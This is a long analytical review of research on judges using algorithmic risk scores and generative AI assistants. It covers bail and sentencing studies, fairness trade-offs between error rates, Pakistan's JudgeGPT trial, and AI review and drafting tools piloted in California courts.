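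The interface should also enforce Newsom's distinction between asking how people use a word and asking for the answer to the case. His second question in *Snell* asked for the answer, since the parties were arguing over whether the trampoline counted. A court could restrict the tool to questions about usage and have it show rival readings side by side, as Razeghi suggests. It could also ask the judge to write down her own reading before she sees any results. If she later changed her mind, she would know that the model had influenced her and could explain why in her judgment.

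## Studies of judges who receive risk scores

American judges who set bail or pass sentence often see a machine's risk score before deciding, whereas the judges in Posner and Saran's comparisons saw no machine output. Researchers have studied how judges use these scores. Bail suits these studies because researchers can later look up whether the defendant came back to court and whether the police arrested him again.

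### Recorded facts, unrecorded facts and noise

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review these studies using a simple framework. A risk tool predicts from *X*, the facts that courts record, such as age, charges and previous convictions. A judge sees *X* and also *U*, facts that nobody has entered in the database, such as a defendant's remorse or his gang tattoo. She is also affected by noise, *ε*, which includes her tiredness, the defendant's manner and anything else that influences her but gives her little information about the risk. The machine's prediction is *f*(*X*) and the judge's is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *f* and *g* are their different ways of combining the information.

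Suppose a tool rates a man as high risk for missing court because he missed two hearings last year. If his lawyer explains that he was in hospital on both dates, the judge has information the tool lacked, and she should lower her estimate. If she lowers it because he is polite and well dressed, she has probably added an error. Both overrides look the same in the court's statistics. Human review can therefore improve or worsen decisions, depending on whether the judge gains more from *U* than she loses to noise and to her own uneven weighing of *X*.

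An override may also express different values rather than a different forecast, because a score does not settle how much risk justifies jail.

The tools are fairly crude. Most use a handful of facts and simple sums rather than modern machine learning. Researchers often take a random person who went on to offend or miss court and a random person who did not, and measure the chance that a tool gives the first a higher score. Guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect tool would get 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review of six pretrial tools that found values from 0.64 to 0.73. A judge with good information about *U* should be able to improve on that accuracy.

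### What judges add to the record

Experiments with invented cases have found that judges share many human biases. An irrelevant number can pull a sentence or an award of damages towards it, and a bad outcome looks more predictable once a judge knows it happened. Similar patterns appear in real cases. Asylum judges in the same system differ greatly in how often they grant claims, even when cases are assigned at random, and some appear more likely to refuse a claim just after granting one. Judges also tend to use less information than they think. In a 2001 experiment on bail, a rule with only two factors best described how 75.5% of the participants decided.

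*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did not test a risk score, but it found evidence of both useful unrecorded facts and a great deal of inconsistency in bail decisions. It examined 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates chose between a personal bond, which lets the defendant go without paying first, and a bond secured by money. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for small decision trees (short charts of yes-or-no questions about recorded facts) that best reproduced the decisions.

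About 18% of the decisions fitted none of a magistrate's good trees. The team read the paperwork for 100 of these and always found either a mistake in the records or a fact missing from the database. For example, two men faced the same class of family assault charge, but only one got a personal bond. He had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, while the other man had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their baby. The database recorded the charge but not how serious the violence was.

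After removing the unexplained decisions, the team could match at least 85% of the rest for 17 of the 21 magistrates. This makes the magistrates look more rule-bound than they are, since the removed decisions were the ones that broke the rules. More troubling, the same magistrate decided similar cases the same way about 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. Unrecorded facts are unlikely to explain the difference, because they should vary about as much within one magistrate's cases as between two magistrates' cases, so much of it must come from the magistrates themselves.

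### Simulated gains in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, did more than any other study to raise hopes for algorithms in bail. It used records from New York City, where judges must by law consider mainly the risk that a defendant will not return to court. This narrow task makes it easier to compare a judge with a predictive program.

The comparison still faces a serious problem because a man in jail cannot miss a court date, and nobody can observe what he would have done if a judge had released him. Assuming that he would have behaved like released people with the same recorded facts could make releasing him look safer than it would have been, because the judge may have jailed him for something in *U* that made him more dangerous than they were.

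Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem because cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. Lenient judges released many people whom a strict judge would have jailed, and records showed how those people behaved after release. The researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released, let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it reached a strict judge's jailing rate, and compared the results with the strict judge's. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

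Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk rather than concentrating on the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offenses and treating low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. In the simulations, using the algorithm could reduce crime, measured mostly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Either could be done while reducing racial disparities.

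The researchers also trained a second model to predict what judges would decide, rather than what defendants would do. This model had only *X*, so it lacked the real judges' unrecorded facts and most of their noise. It still reduced crime more than the real judges did. Overall, whatever those judges added to the record seems to have made their predictions worse.

Later work on the same data supports a narrower conclusion. Ashesh Rambachan estimated in 2024 that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm only where such mistakes occurred improved the results, but whether replacing every decision would be better depended on how one weighed jailing fewer people against preventing more misconduct. Both studies simulated replacing the judge, so neither tested what happens when a judge receives a score and can ignore it.

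### Two randomised trials of one score

Before 2020, most evidence on the effects of giving judges risk scores came from comparing courts before and after they adopted a tool. A 2019 review combined 22 such observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a tool and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts that adopt a tool often make other changes at the same time, and a before-and-after study cannot easily separate the tool's effect from the effects of those changes.

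*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial to test a modern risk score on judges' real decisions. The trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA is based on nine facts, all about criminal history except the defendant's age. It rates the risks of missing court and of any new crime from 1 to 6, and flags some people as likely to commit a violent crime. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, which in Dane County is either cash bail or a signature bond, a promise to return to court that requires no payment.

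A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the judge received a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the history behind them only in even-numbered cases. In every case the judge read a police officer's account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or past conduct. The judges therefore had access to a good deal of *U*.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, about 40% of the cases enrolled. Judges who received the PSA's recommendation agreed with it 75.5% of the time, and judges who did not receive it happened to agree with it 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly report the 70% figure as the rate at which judges who received the PSA followed it. Receiving the PSA increased agreement by less than six percentage points, and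 the rest of the agreement is not evidence that judges were following a machine.

To test whether the judges also became more accurate, the researchers had to deal with the same unobserved outcomes as Kleinberg and colleagues. Randomisation helped, because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If, in every 1,000 cases, judges with the PSA release ten more people who then behave well than judges without it, they must have imposed needless cash bail on about ten fewer. The researchers can therefore measure the difference in needless bail decisions between the groups, though not the total number.

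Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in how many mistakes judges made with and without the PSA. This held whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a violent one, and it held for men and women and for white and non-white defendants. The earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues had found hints, based on small groups, that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, with little effect on racial differences.

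The researchers also estimated that if the court had always followed the PSA's recommendations, it would have imposed cash bail needlessly on substantially more people. Llama 3, an open-weight language model from 2024, did worse still. Given the same recorded facts and asked to decide, it was also harsher than the judges and made more mistakes overall. Current models are much stronger, but a better model given only those facts would still lack what the lawyers had told the judge.

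These comparisons do not establish that the judges were better at prediction. The PSA's harshness depends partly on where Dane County set the line between a signature bond and cash bail, and a more lenient line would have produced fewer needless bail decisions from the same scores. The comparison also depends on how much weight each mistake gets. Judges were clearly preferable to the PSA only for someone who thought needless bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing a person who then missed court. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. The PSA was not clearly preferable at any weighting from 0.01 to 100.

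A second trial, in Utah, complicates the impression that the PSA hardly matters. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on 9,855 first arrests in four counties. Utah judges made the first decision about bail from a file, with no hearing. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history they chose to look up and, in a random half of cases, the PSA. The published figures allow a comparison of the two places:

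| | Dane County without PSA | Dane County with PSA | Utah without PSA | Utah with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge required no cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Judge agreed with the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42% | 48% |

In both Dane County and Utah, judges' agreement with the PSA's recommendations rose by about six percentage points. In Dane County, where the recommendations were harsher than the judges' own decisions, this hardly changed the total number of people who had to pay bail. In Utah, where the recommendations were far more lenient than the judges' own decisions, the share of people released without cash bail rose by more than five points. With almost 5,000 cases in each group, that increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The same score can therefore affect release rates differently depending on the local formula and on how judges were already deciding cases.

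Utah judges overrode the PSA more often than Dane County judges, even though they had no hearing and so knew less about the defendant beyond the record. Their overrides probably reflected a stricter attitude to bail more than special knowledge. They may also have neglected useful information in the criminal record. Among people released by judges who had not seen the PSA, 9.8% of those for whom it would have recommended release were arrested again within two years, compared with 17.4% of the others.

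*Triage Score* also explains why a high score alone does not justify bail. A conventional score estimates what a person will do if released, not whether bail would change it. Some people will offend with or without bail, and others will stay out of trouble either way. Cash bail prevents crime only among people who would offend without it but not with it. It may even lead a few people to offend, perhaps because they lose their jobs while in jail. A judge who takes "high risk" to mean "bail will help" has misinterpreted the score, even if the estimate is exactly right.

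Both analyses cover only each person's first arrest in the study, because the first decision can affect whether the person is arrested again. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) reports that 968 of the 4,445 people in a larger Dane County dataset had at least two cases. Judges may use a score differently for someone they have released before.

### Virginia's sentencing tool

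Sentencing gives judges more reasons to depart from a score, because punishment is supposed to reflect blame as well as risk. In 2003, Virginia introduced a tool to identify low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes whom judges could divert from prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the tool led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the tool's influence weakened over the years.

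Judges often departed from the recommendations, and the defendant's age was one of the main reasons. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a risk score. At sentencing, however, judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider the young less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high score may fully understand the risk. Researchers who count her decision as a failed prediction would misunderstand her aim.

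Judges were also more likely to depart towards longer sentences when the defendant was Black, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take as a possible sign of bias against an out-group. A judge who is free to depart from a formula can consider blame, which the formula leaves out, but can also act on prejudice. The total number of overrides does not show how often judges do each.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened in Virginia if judges had always followed the tool's advice on diversion. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. This roughly matches what the legislature wanted. However, the simulation assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had used unrecorded facts to identify and imprison the more dangerous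 people, reoffending would have risen by more than the simulation estimated.

### Whose overrides improve on the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied whether bail judges add knowledge or mistakes when they override an algorithm's recommendations. The 62 judges in the study received cases more or less at random and often overrode the recommendations. In a 2023 version of the paper, the economists estimated that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm.

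To find out why, the economists collected details from the case reports that the algorithm had not used, including homelessness, out-of-state addresses, aggravating circumstances and the recommendation of a pretrial officer. The successful judges were much less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced charges of violence against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were much more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this did little to predict misconduct. Adding these details to a model improved its predictions of the successful judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the unsuccessful judges' decisions. This suggests that only the successful judges used the extra facts consistently.

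The explanation is tentative because it rests on few judges, but it fits the framework well. All the judges had access to *U*, but only a minority knew which parts of it mattered. An out-of-state address seems relevant because a defendant from another state might go home and not come back. A judge who acts on it could give a sensible reason for her override and still be wrong. Requiring written reasons would therefore not by itself separate good overrides from bad ones.

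A court could respond by allowing overrides only from judges with a good record, but it would need many cases to identify them, and some judges would look skilled by luck. It might do better to learn from the skilled judges. If aggravating circumstances predict misconduct, clerks can record them and developers can add them to the formula, so that part of *U* becomes part of *X*. The Harris County study also suggests this approach, since many decisions that seemed inexplicable there depended on facts recorded on a form but missing from the database. Courts would still need judges to consider facts that nobody anticipated, such as the two dates in hospital.

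### Laboratory work and the 2026 parole experiment

Laboratory studies allow tighter control than courts, but the participants are usually members of the public reading brief descriptions. In the best-known experiment, published in 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that such people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, the commercial risk score at issue in *State v. Loomis* (2016). But Dressel and Farid told participants after each answer whether they were right, which judges never learn so quickly. When later researchers left out this feedback, people did considerably worse.

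Machine advice had modest effects in such studies. In a 2019 experiment, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's. That same year, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that people who saw a risk score predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the score alone. The score also affected predictions about Black and white high-risk defendants differently.

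*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning about a machine's bias makes people fairer. The researchers asked 48 Americans, none of them experts, to grant or deny parole to people whose profiles gave a name, photograph, age, sex, ethnicity and criminal history. They built the profiles from COMPAS data so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of how biased the AI was. The recommendations and charts were simulated, and the recommendations were right exactly half the time.

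Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions, but the gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and on white candidates shrank from 26.6 percentage points to 11.1. The gap between men and women shrank similarly. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer.

The design offers a simpler explanation. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. With only four Black and four white candidates, one lucky guess moves a participant's accuracy for a group by 25 points, so even a completely unbiased person will usually show a large gap. For someone who is right 60% of the time regardless of race, the average gap from chance alone is easy to calculate:

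| Condition | Decisions | Average racial gap observed | Average gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| With recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| With recommendation and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the experiment showed no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions. But chance would produce almost the whole pattern, so the experiment provides little evidence that the charts reduced bias. Repeating it with equal numbers of decisions would easily settle whether they did.

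### Do judges defer to scores?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores, a form of automation bias that worries many lawyers. Judges often override the scores, and in Virginia the scores lost influence over time, which is not what growing deference would produce.

This evidence shows that judges do not adopt every recommendation the machine makes. It does not rule out automation bias in particular cases, because a judge can override many sound recommendations and still accept some bad ones. In Dane County, judges' agreement with the PSA rose but their accuracy did not, so any errors the recommendations prevented must have been roughly offset by errors they caused.

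The parole experiment gives a clearer, if small, sign of deference. The recommendations carried no information, so a participant who ignored them would have agreed with them about 50% of the time. Participants actually agreed 59% of the time, and 57% when they also saw the chart about bias. The difference between those two rates was not statistically significant. The participants were not judges, though, and had no lawyer to point out what the machine had missed.

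### Choosing among measures of fairness

Even a judge who used a risk score perfectly could not resolve a conflict between two measures of fairness by paying closer attention to individual cases. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Both statements were broadly true. When an imperfect score has the same meaning for two groups, but one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending, a larger share of that group's non-reoffenders will generally receive high scores.

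The positive predictive value, *PPV*, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend. The true positive rate, *TPR*, is the share of reoffenders who have the label. The false positive rate, *FPR*, is the share of non-reoffenders who have the label. The base rate, *p*, is the share of the whole group that reoffends.

Out of everyone in the group, a share *p* × *TPR* both reoffends and has the label. For each such person, (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* others have the label without reoffending. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the share who do not reoffend, gives

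*FPR* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* × *TPR*

If two groups have different base rates but the same *PPV* and *TPR*, their false positive rates must differ, unless the label is never wrong or never catches anyone. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with *PPV* and *TPR* both at 0.6:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with the label | 300 | 120 |
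| Everyone with the label | 500 | 200 |
| People with the label who do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 80 of 800 = 10% |

The label means the same thing in both groups, since 60% of the people who have it reoffend. But someone who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to receive it in the first group, and can reasonably call that unfair. A developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 10% and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the label would then catch only 15% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 60% in the other group. People living near the reoffenders it missed, who may well belong to the same group, could also call that unfair.

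Better prediction would shrink these differences, but only perfect prediction would remove them. The base rates are also questionable, because courts usually measure reoffending by new arrests. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have a higher recorded rate for the same behaviour. Missed court dates are a safer measure because they depend less on where the police go.

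Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most. A judge hearing a single case is badly placed to do this because she cannot see error rates across thousands of cases, and if she privately discounts one group's scores, another judge may not. A legislature or court system can make the choice openly before anyone uses the tool, and revise it once there are results. If neither does, the developer makes the choice. The charts in the parole experiment measured bias by differences in *PPV*, so they would have shown no bias between the two groups in the table.

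## Trials and pilots of generative AI in working courts

A language model can give a judge a legal argument, a summary of the evidence or a finished draft, so she has much more to check than with a risk score, which is a single number. Courts have only recently started testing such tools, and the largest study so far comes from Pakistan.

### The JudgeGPT trial

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial courts hold most of the country's 2.26 million pending cases. In *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash describe JudgeGPT, an assistant they built for these courts with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges. They tested it with 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts, about half of the country's trial judges. All of them had volunteered, and chance decided which of three groups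 each one joined:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | March 2024, September 2024 or February 2025 |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | February 2025 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general | February 2025 |

The groups are unequal because the Academy wanted more judges to have the tool and the targeted course. That course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting, saw examples of good and bad answers, and learned to check the model's output against the sources. The generic course covered search tools, machine learning and the biases of AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

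JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, which are well behind today's best. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, with a keyword search that picks ten passages from 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes for each question. The model has hidden instructions to cite only cases it has received. The keyword search can miss a relevant case that uses different words.

The judge sees an answer with footnotes and can open each one to check whether a cited case exists and supports the point, but she is not required to. She can edit the text, ask again or ignore the answer, and she alone decides the case.

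### What the targeted course changed

Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had on average logged in nearly 60 times and sent more than 200 prompts, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts for judges with generic training. Access alone evidently made few judges regular users.

The course also affected what judges asked JudgeGPT to do. General questions about the law were the most common use, at about 40% of the average judge's conversations. Judges with targeted training asked relatively fewer of these questions and more often asked it to improve their own text or summarise a document. The lecturers had recommended these tasks as safer. A judge can quickly compare an edited paragraph with her own draft, but she may have to do the research herself to check a general answer about the law.

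This suggests that a course can teach judges to choose tasks whose results they can easily check. It is weaker evidence that the course taught them to interpret the results well, because Mehmood and colleagues do not report how often judges opened the footnotes or spotted a mistake.

In about a fifth of prompts, judges still asked the AI to do the core of their work. One judge asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail. Another described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" The chat logs don't show whether a judge treated the reply as one possible reading and tested it against her own, or hurriedly copied it into the order.

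A weakness of the comparison between the two courses is that most judges with targeted training started months before anyone with generic training. Only 218 judges with targeted training started at the same time as the generic group. Among those 218, the share who said they often used generative AI in their work was 7.7 percentage points higher than in the control group. Among judges with generic training, it was 6.8 points higher. Either difference could be due to chance. The gap in recorded use of JudgeGPT is much too large to dismiss, but part of it may be because the first judges to get the tool were enthusiastic about it.

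About 55% of judges in the control group, who had no access to JudgeGPT, reported using AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compared a specialised assistant with whatever chatbots judges had found for themselves. This is a realistic comparison, but it doesn't measure the effect of using AI against using none.

### The 6.3% increase in resolved cases

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that introducing JudgeGPT with targeted training raised the number of cases resolved by 6.3% in a typical district. They compared districts where many judges had received targeted training in March 2024 with districts where few or none had, looking at how much each district's output had grown since earlier years. The estimate does not compare the study's three groups because the official statistics count cases by district and year, and the latest available ones ended in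 December 2024, before the generic and control groups had begun their courses.

A district would resolve an estimated 9,239 more cases a year if all its judges had the training rather than none. In the median district, about 20% of judges had it, which implies about 1,848 extra cases a year (0.2 × 9,239), or 6.3% of the average district's 29,200.

The increase is surprisingly large given how little the judges used the assistant. If the trained fifth of judges produced all of it, each of them resolved about 32% more cases (6.3% ÷ 0.2), and most of the year's gain had to come after the course in March and April. Yet these judges decided 25 to 30 cases a week and sent about five prompts, or one for every five or six cases, and they did not report working longer hours. That much use could save some time, but it is hard to see how it could raise a judge's output by a third. Perhaps trained judges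 also used other chatbots more, or passed on what they had learned to colleagues.

The estimate also calls for caution because only the order of training was randomized, not the number of judges who volunteered in each district. A district with many ambitious judges might have had more volunteers and sped up even without the training. However, the researchers found no significant differences before the training between districts with many trained judges and districts with few, and their estimate stayed positive when they left out any one region.

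However, their summary statistics list a maximum of 48 for the share of judges trained, although a share cannot exceed 1. They also include one district that resolved 682,933 cases in a year, 23 times the average. Such extreme values can dominate an estimate. When the researchers used the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of the share, the effect was still positive but only marginally significant. Courts with more trained judges may well have resolved more cases, but the 6.3% estimate of the increase is very uncertain. The researchers' calculation that JudgeGPT saves about $38 for every dollar spent depends on the same estimate.

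### Quality without a count of errors

A court can resolve more cases by deciding them carelessly, so Mehmood and colleagues looked for signs of lower quality. They first counted appeals to other judges within the district courts, which averaged about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases and fell by less than 1% in districts with more trained judges. This is mildly reassuring, but people who wrongly lose may not appeal, as Huq's discussion of housing assistance showed, especially if they have no lawyer. The figures also don't show whether the appeals succeeded. The researchers expect useful data on reversals by higher courts to take several years.

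The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions that participating judges wrote before and after the courses. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to compare earlier and later opinions by the same judge for clarity, use of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. With only 259 judges in this analysis, chance could explain the difference. Two Pakistani lawyers who independently judged 90 of the pairs agreed with the model 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, so the model was about as reliable as another lawyer.

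The opinions did not become noticeably longer or harder to read, and the researchers found no increase in biased language about women or religion. But judges had handed in the opinions as coursework, which may have been better than their everyday work. More importantly, a reader who sees only the opinion can judge whether it is clear and well argued, but cannot tell whether the judge believed the right witness.

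Nobody recorded how often JudgeGPT gave judges in Pakistan's district courts a wrong answer, how often the judges noticed, or how often they rejected a right one. Those figures are needed to work out whether human review helps. The judges sent about 270,000 prompts. If 1% of the answers contained a serious error and judges missed half of those errors, about 1,350 would have got through. The courts resolve over three million cases a year, so these errors would hardly change their statistics. To find such errors, someone would have to check the answers in a random sample of conversations against the law and compare them with what the judges finally wrote.

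### Default judgments in Los Angeles

Researchers at Stanford checked a tool's answers one by one. They chose a task that makes this easier, the review of default judgments, in which a court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded.

Only 6% of defendants respond to debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Many of the plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that purchase unpaid debts and try to collect them. California law requires them to document each debt, but when the defendant does not respond, no opposing party points out missing documents. The court's staff review up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt cases. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements against filings that average 55 pages.

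In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the debt buyer's request. A person had reviewed each case for the court, but had too little time to do it properly. For the audit, three law students checked each case separately, and the majority view counted as correct. In 4% of the cases the court should have refused judgment, for example because the debt was too old to sue over. In 10% it should have awarded less, and in 32% it should have required the plaintiff to correct the paperwork first. If the 4% figure holds for all 30,000 requests a year, the court enters about 1,200 judgments a year that it should have refused.

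The team worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build what they call the Default Assistant. It covers seven requirements and divides most of them into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint states the date of the last payment. It works in five steps:

1. Software converts the scanned filings into text and stores them page by page.
2. For each question, a search retrieves the four or ten most relevant pages, depending on the requirement.
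3. A language model, GPT-4.1, extracts the quotes and tables that bear on the question.
4. Ordinary code looks for each extract in the original filing, replaces it with an exact copy, and discards any extract it cannot find.
5. The model uses the remaining extracts to recommend "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and writes a short explanation with citations.

The fourth step keeps invented quotes from reaching the reviewer, but the model can still misinterpret a genuine quote, and the search can miss the relevant page.

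For each question, the reviewer sees the Assistant's recommendation, the explanation and the quotes, with a link to the highlighted passage on the original page. In one case, the Assistant quotes a sentence in the complaint that gives the last payment date as 4 December 2022. The reviewer can open that page, compare the date with the sworn evidence, and work out whether the plaintiff sued within the four-year limit. She then marks each question, whatever the Assistant recommended, and can read the whole file. In court, a staff attorney would do this work and a judge would make the final decision.

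### Testing the reviewers

Worledge and colleagues tested the Assistant with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Half of the reviews used the Assistant's recommendations, and the other half used the same website and checklist without them. On average, students with the Assistant were correct about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those without it, and spent 26% less time on each requirement.

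The accuracy figures look less impressive beside a reviewer who simply approves everything. Most filings satisfy most requirements, so such a reviewer would usually be right. The last column below calculates her accuracy from the number of defects the researchers report:

| Requirement | Defects in 204 reviews | Student alone | Assistant alone | Student with Assistant | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
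| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 78% | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% | 89% | 92% | 91% |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 90% | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| Balance owed | 14 | 86% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 88% | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |

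Approving everything would be right 94% of the time, averaged over the seven requirements, the same as a student with the Assistant, but it would never catch a defect. Accuracy also gives equal weight to a wrongful judgment, which may lead to deductions from someone's wages, and extra paperwork for a debt buyer.

The number of defects caught is therefore more informative, though the groups are small. In each half of the study, 11 reviews involved a defect that should have prevented judgment. Students caught 8 of these without the Assistant and 9 with it. In 18 reviews per half, the plaintiff was asking for too much, and students caught 11 of these without the Assistant and 17 with it. Students also wrongly reported a defect serious enough to prevent judgment in about 35 sound cases without the Assistant, compared with about 17 with it.

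The human contribution was smaller. Students with the Assistant did better than the Assistant alone on six requirements, by one to three points, and worse by two points on whether the request matched the complaint. These differences may be due to chance. Students caught most of the Assistant's mistakes but accepted some on points that students working alone got right, which is consistent with automation bias. Their review seems to have removed slightly more errors than it added.

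The most important comparison may be between the court and the students who worked without the Assistant. The court had granted all 92 requests in one random sample, including six with defects that should have prevented judgment. The unaided students caught about three-quarters of such defects, but they had more than twice as much time and a checklist, which the court's standard procedure does not include. A checklist and a few more minutes would probably prevent some of the court's mistakes without a language model, although the Assistant may be the only affordable way to provide that time.

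The Assistant performed almost equally well when the researchers replaced defendants' names with names typical of different races and sexes. This is less surprising than it would be for bail decisions, because most of the questions are about dates, sums and documents.

The students were new to the work and used the Assistant for a few hours at most. Court staff know the filings better, but after months of mostly correct recommendations they may stop opening the links. They may also be tempted to look only at the cases the Assistant flags, in which case any defect it missed would reach the judge unseen by staff. The experiment did not test this, since students reviewed every requirement in every case. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which could show whether either problem develops.

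The law may also change during that time. Several of the court's judges are considering a stricter approach to hearsay, meaning evidence that repeats what someone said or wrote outside court. The team built the Assistant so that engineers can add or remove a requirement without rebuilding the rest, but the team admits that changing software takes more work and skill than changing a practice. Staff could still depart from a coded requirement when marking a case if they noticed that the requirement was out of date.

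### The Learned Hand pilots

The Los Angeles court is also testing a tool for drafting rulings, a less mechanical task. The company Learned Hand, named after a famous American judge, combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to do some of a law clerk's work. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) describes the pilot, which began in February 2026 under a contract worth about $314,000, and a smaller $10,000 pilot in Riverside County.

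In Los Angeles, six civil judges and their research attorneys use the tool to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, which are provisional decisions that California judges can give the parties before they argue a motion. According to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report, the tool can condense hundreds of pages of filings and imitate a judge's writing style from samples. Judges must review and edit each draft before it becomes a tentative ruling, and can change any part of it.

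In Riverside, seven civil and probate attorneys have access to generative AI, mainly to draft research memos for judges. The court's chief executive says that nobody uses it for tentative rulings. A judge may therefore receive a memo that an attorney has already checked, and decide how far to rely on it.

The company offers a feature called Deep Verify, which compares every sentence of a draft order with its cited sources. This should catch many invented cases and unsupported statements. It is less likely to reveal an argument that the draft leaves out, because there is no sentence to check. The irrelevant pages in Rodriguez's first AI draft might also have passed, since a sentence can be accurate without bearing on the issue.

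Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, worries more about judges seeing a draft before they have formed their own view. He says that even a human clerk's proposed ruling greatly influences a judge at that stage. A judge outside the pilot told reporters that an AI draft becomes a "reference point" even for someone who rejects it. The earlier studies of how irrelevant numbers influence judges make this plausible, but nobody has published evidence on whether Learned Hand's drafts have this effect. Requiring judges to edit the drafts does not remove the risk, since a judge can rewrite many sentences without reconsidering the result.

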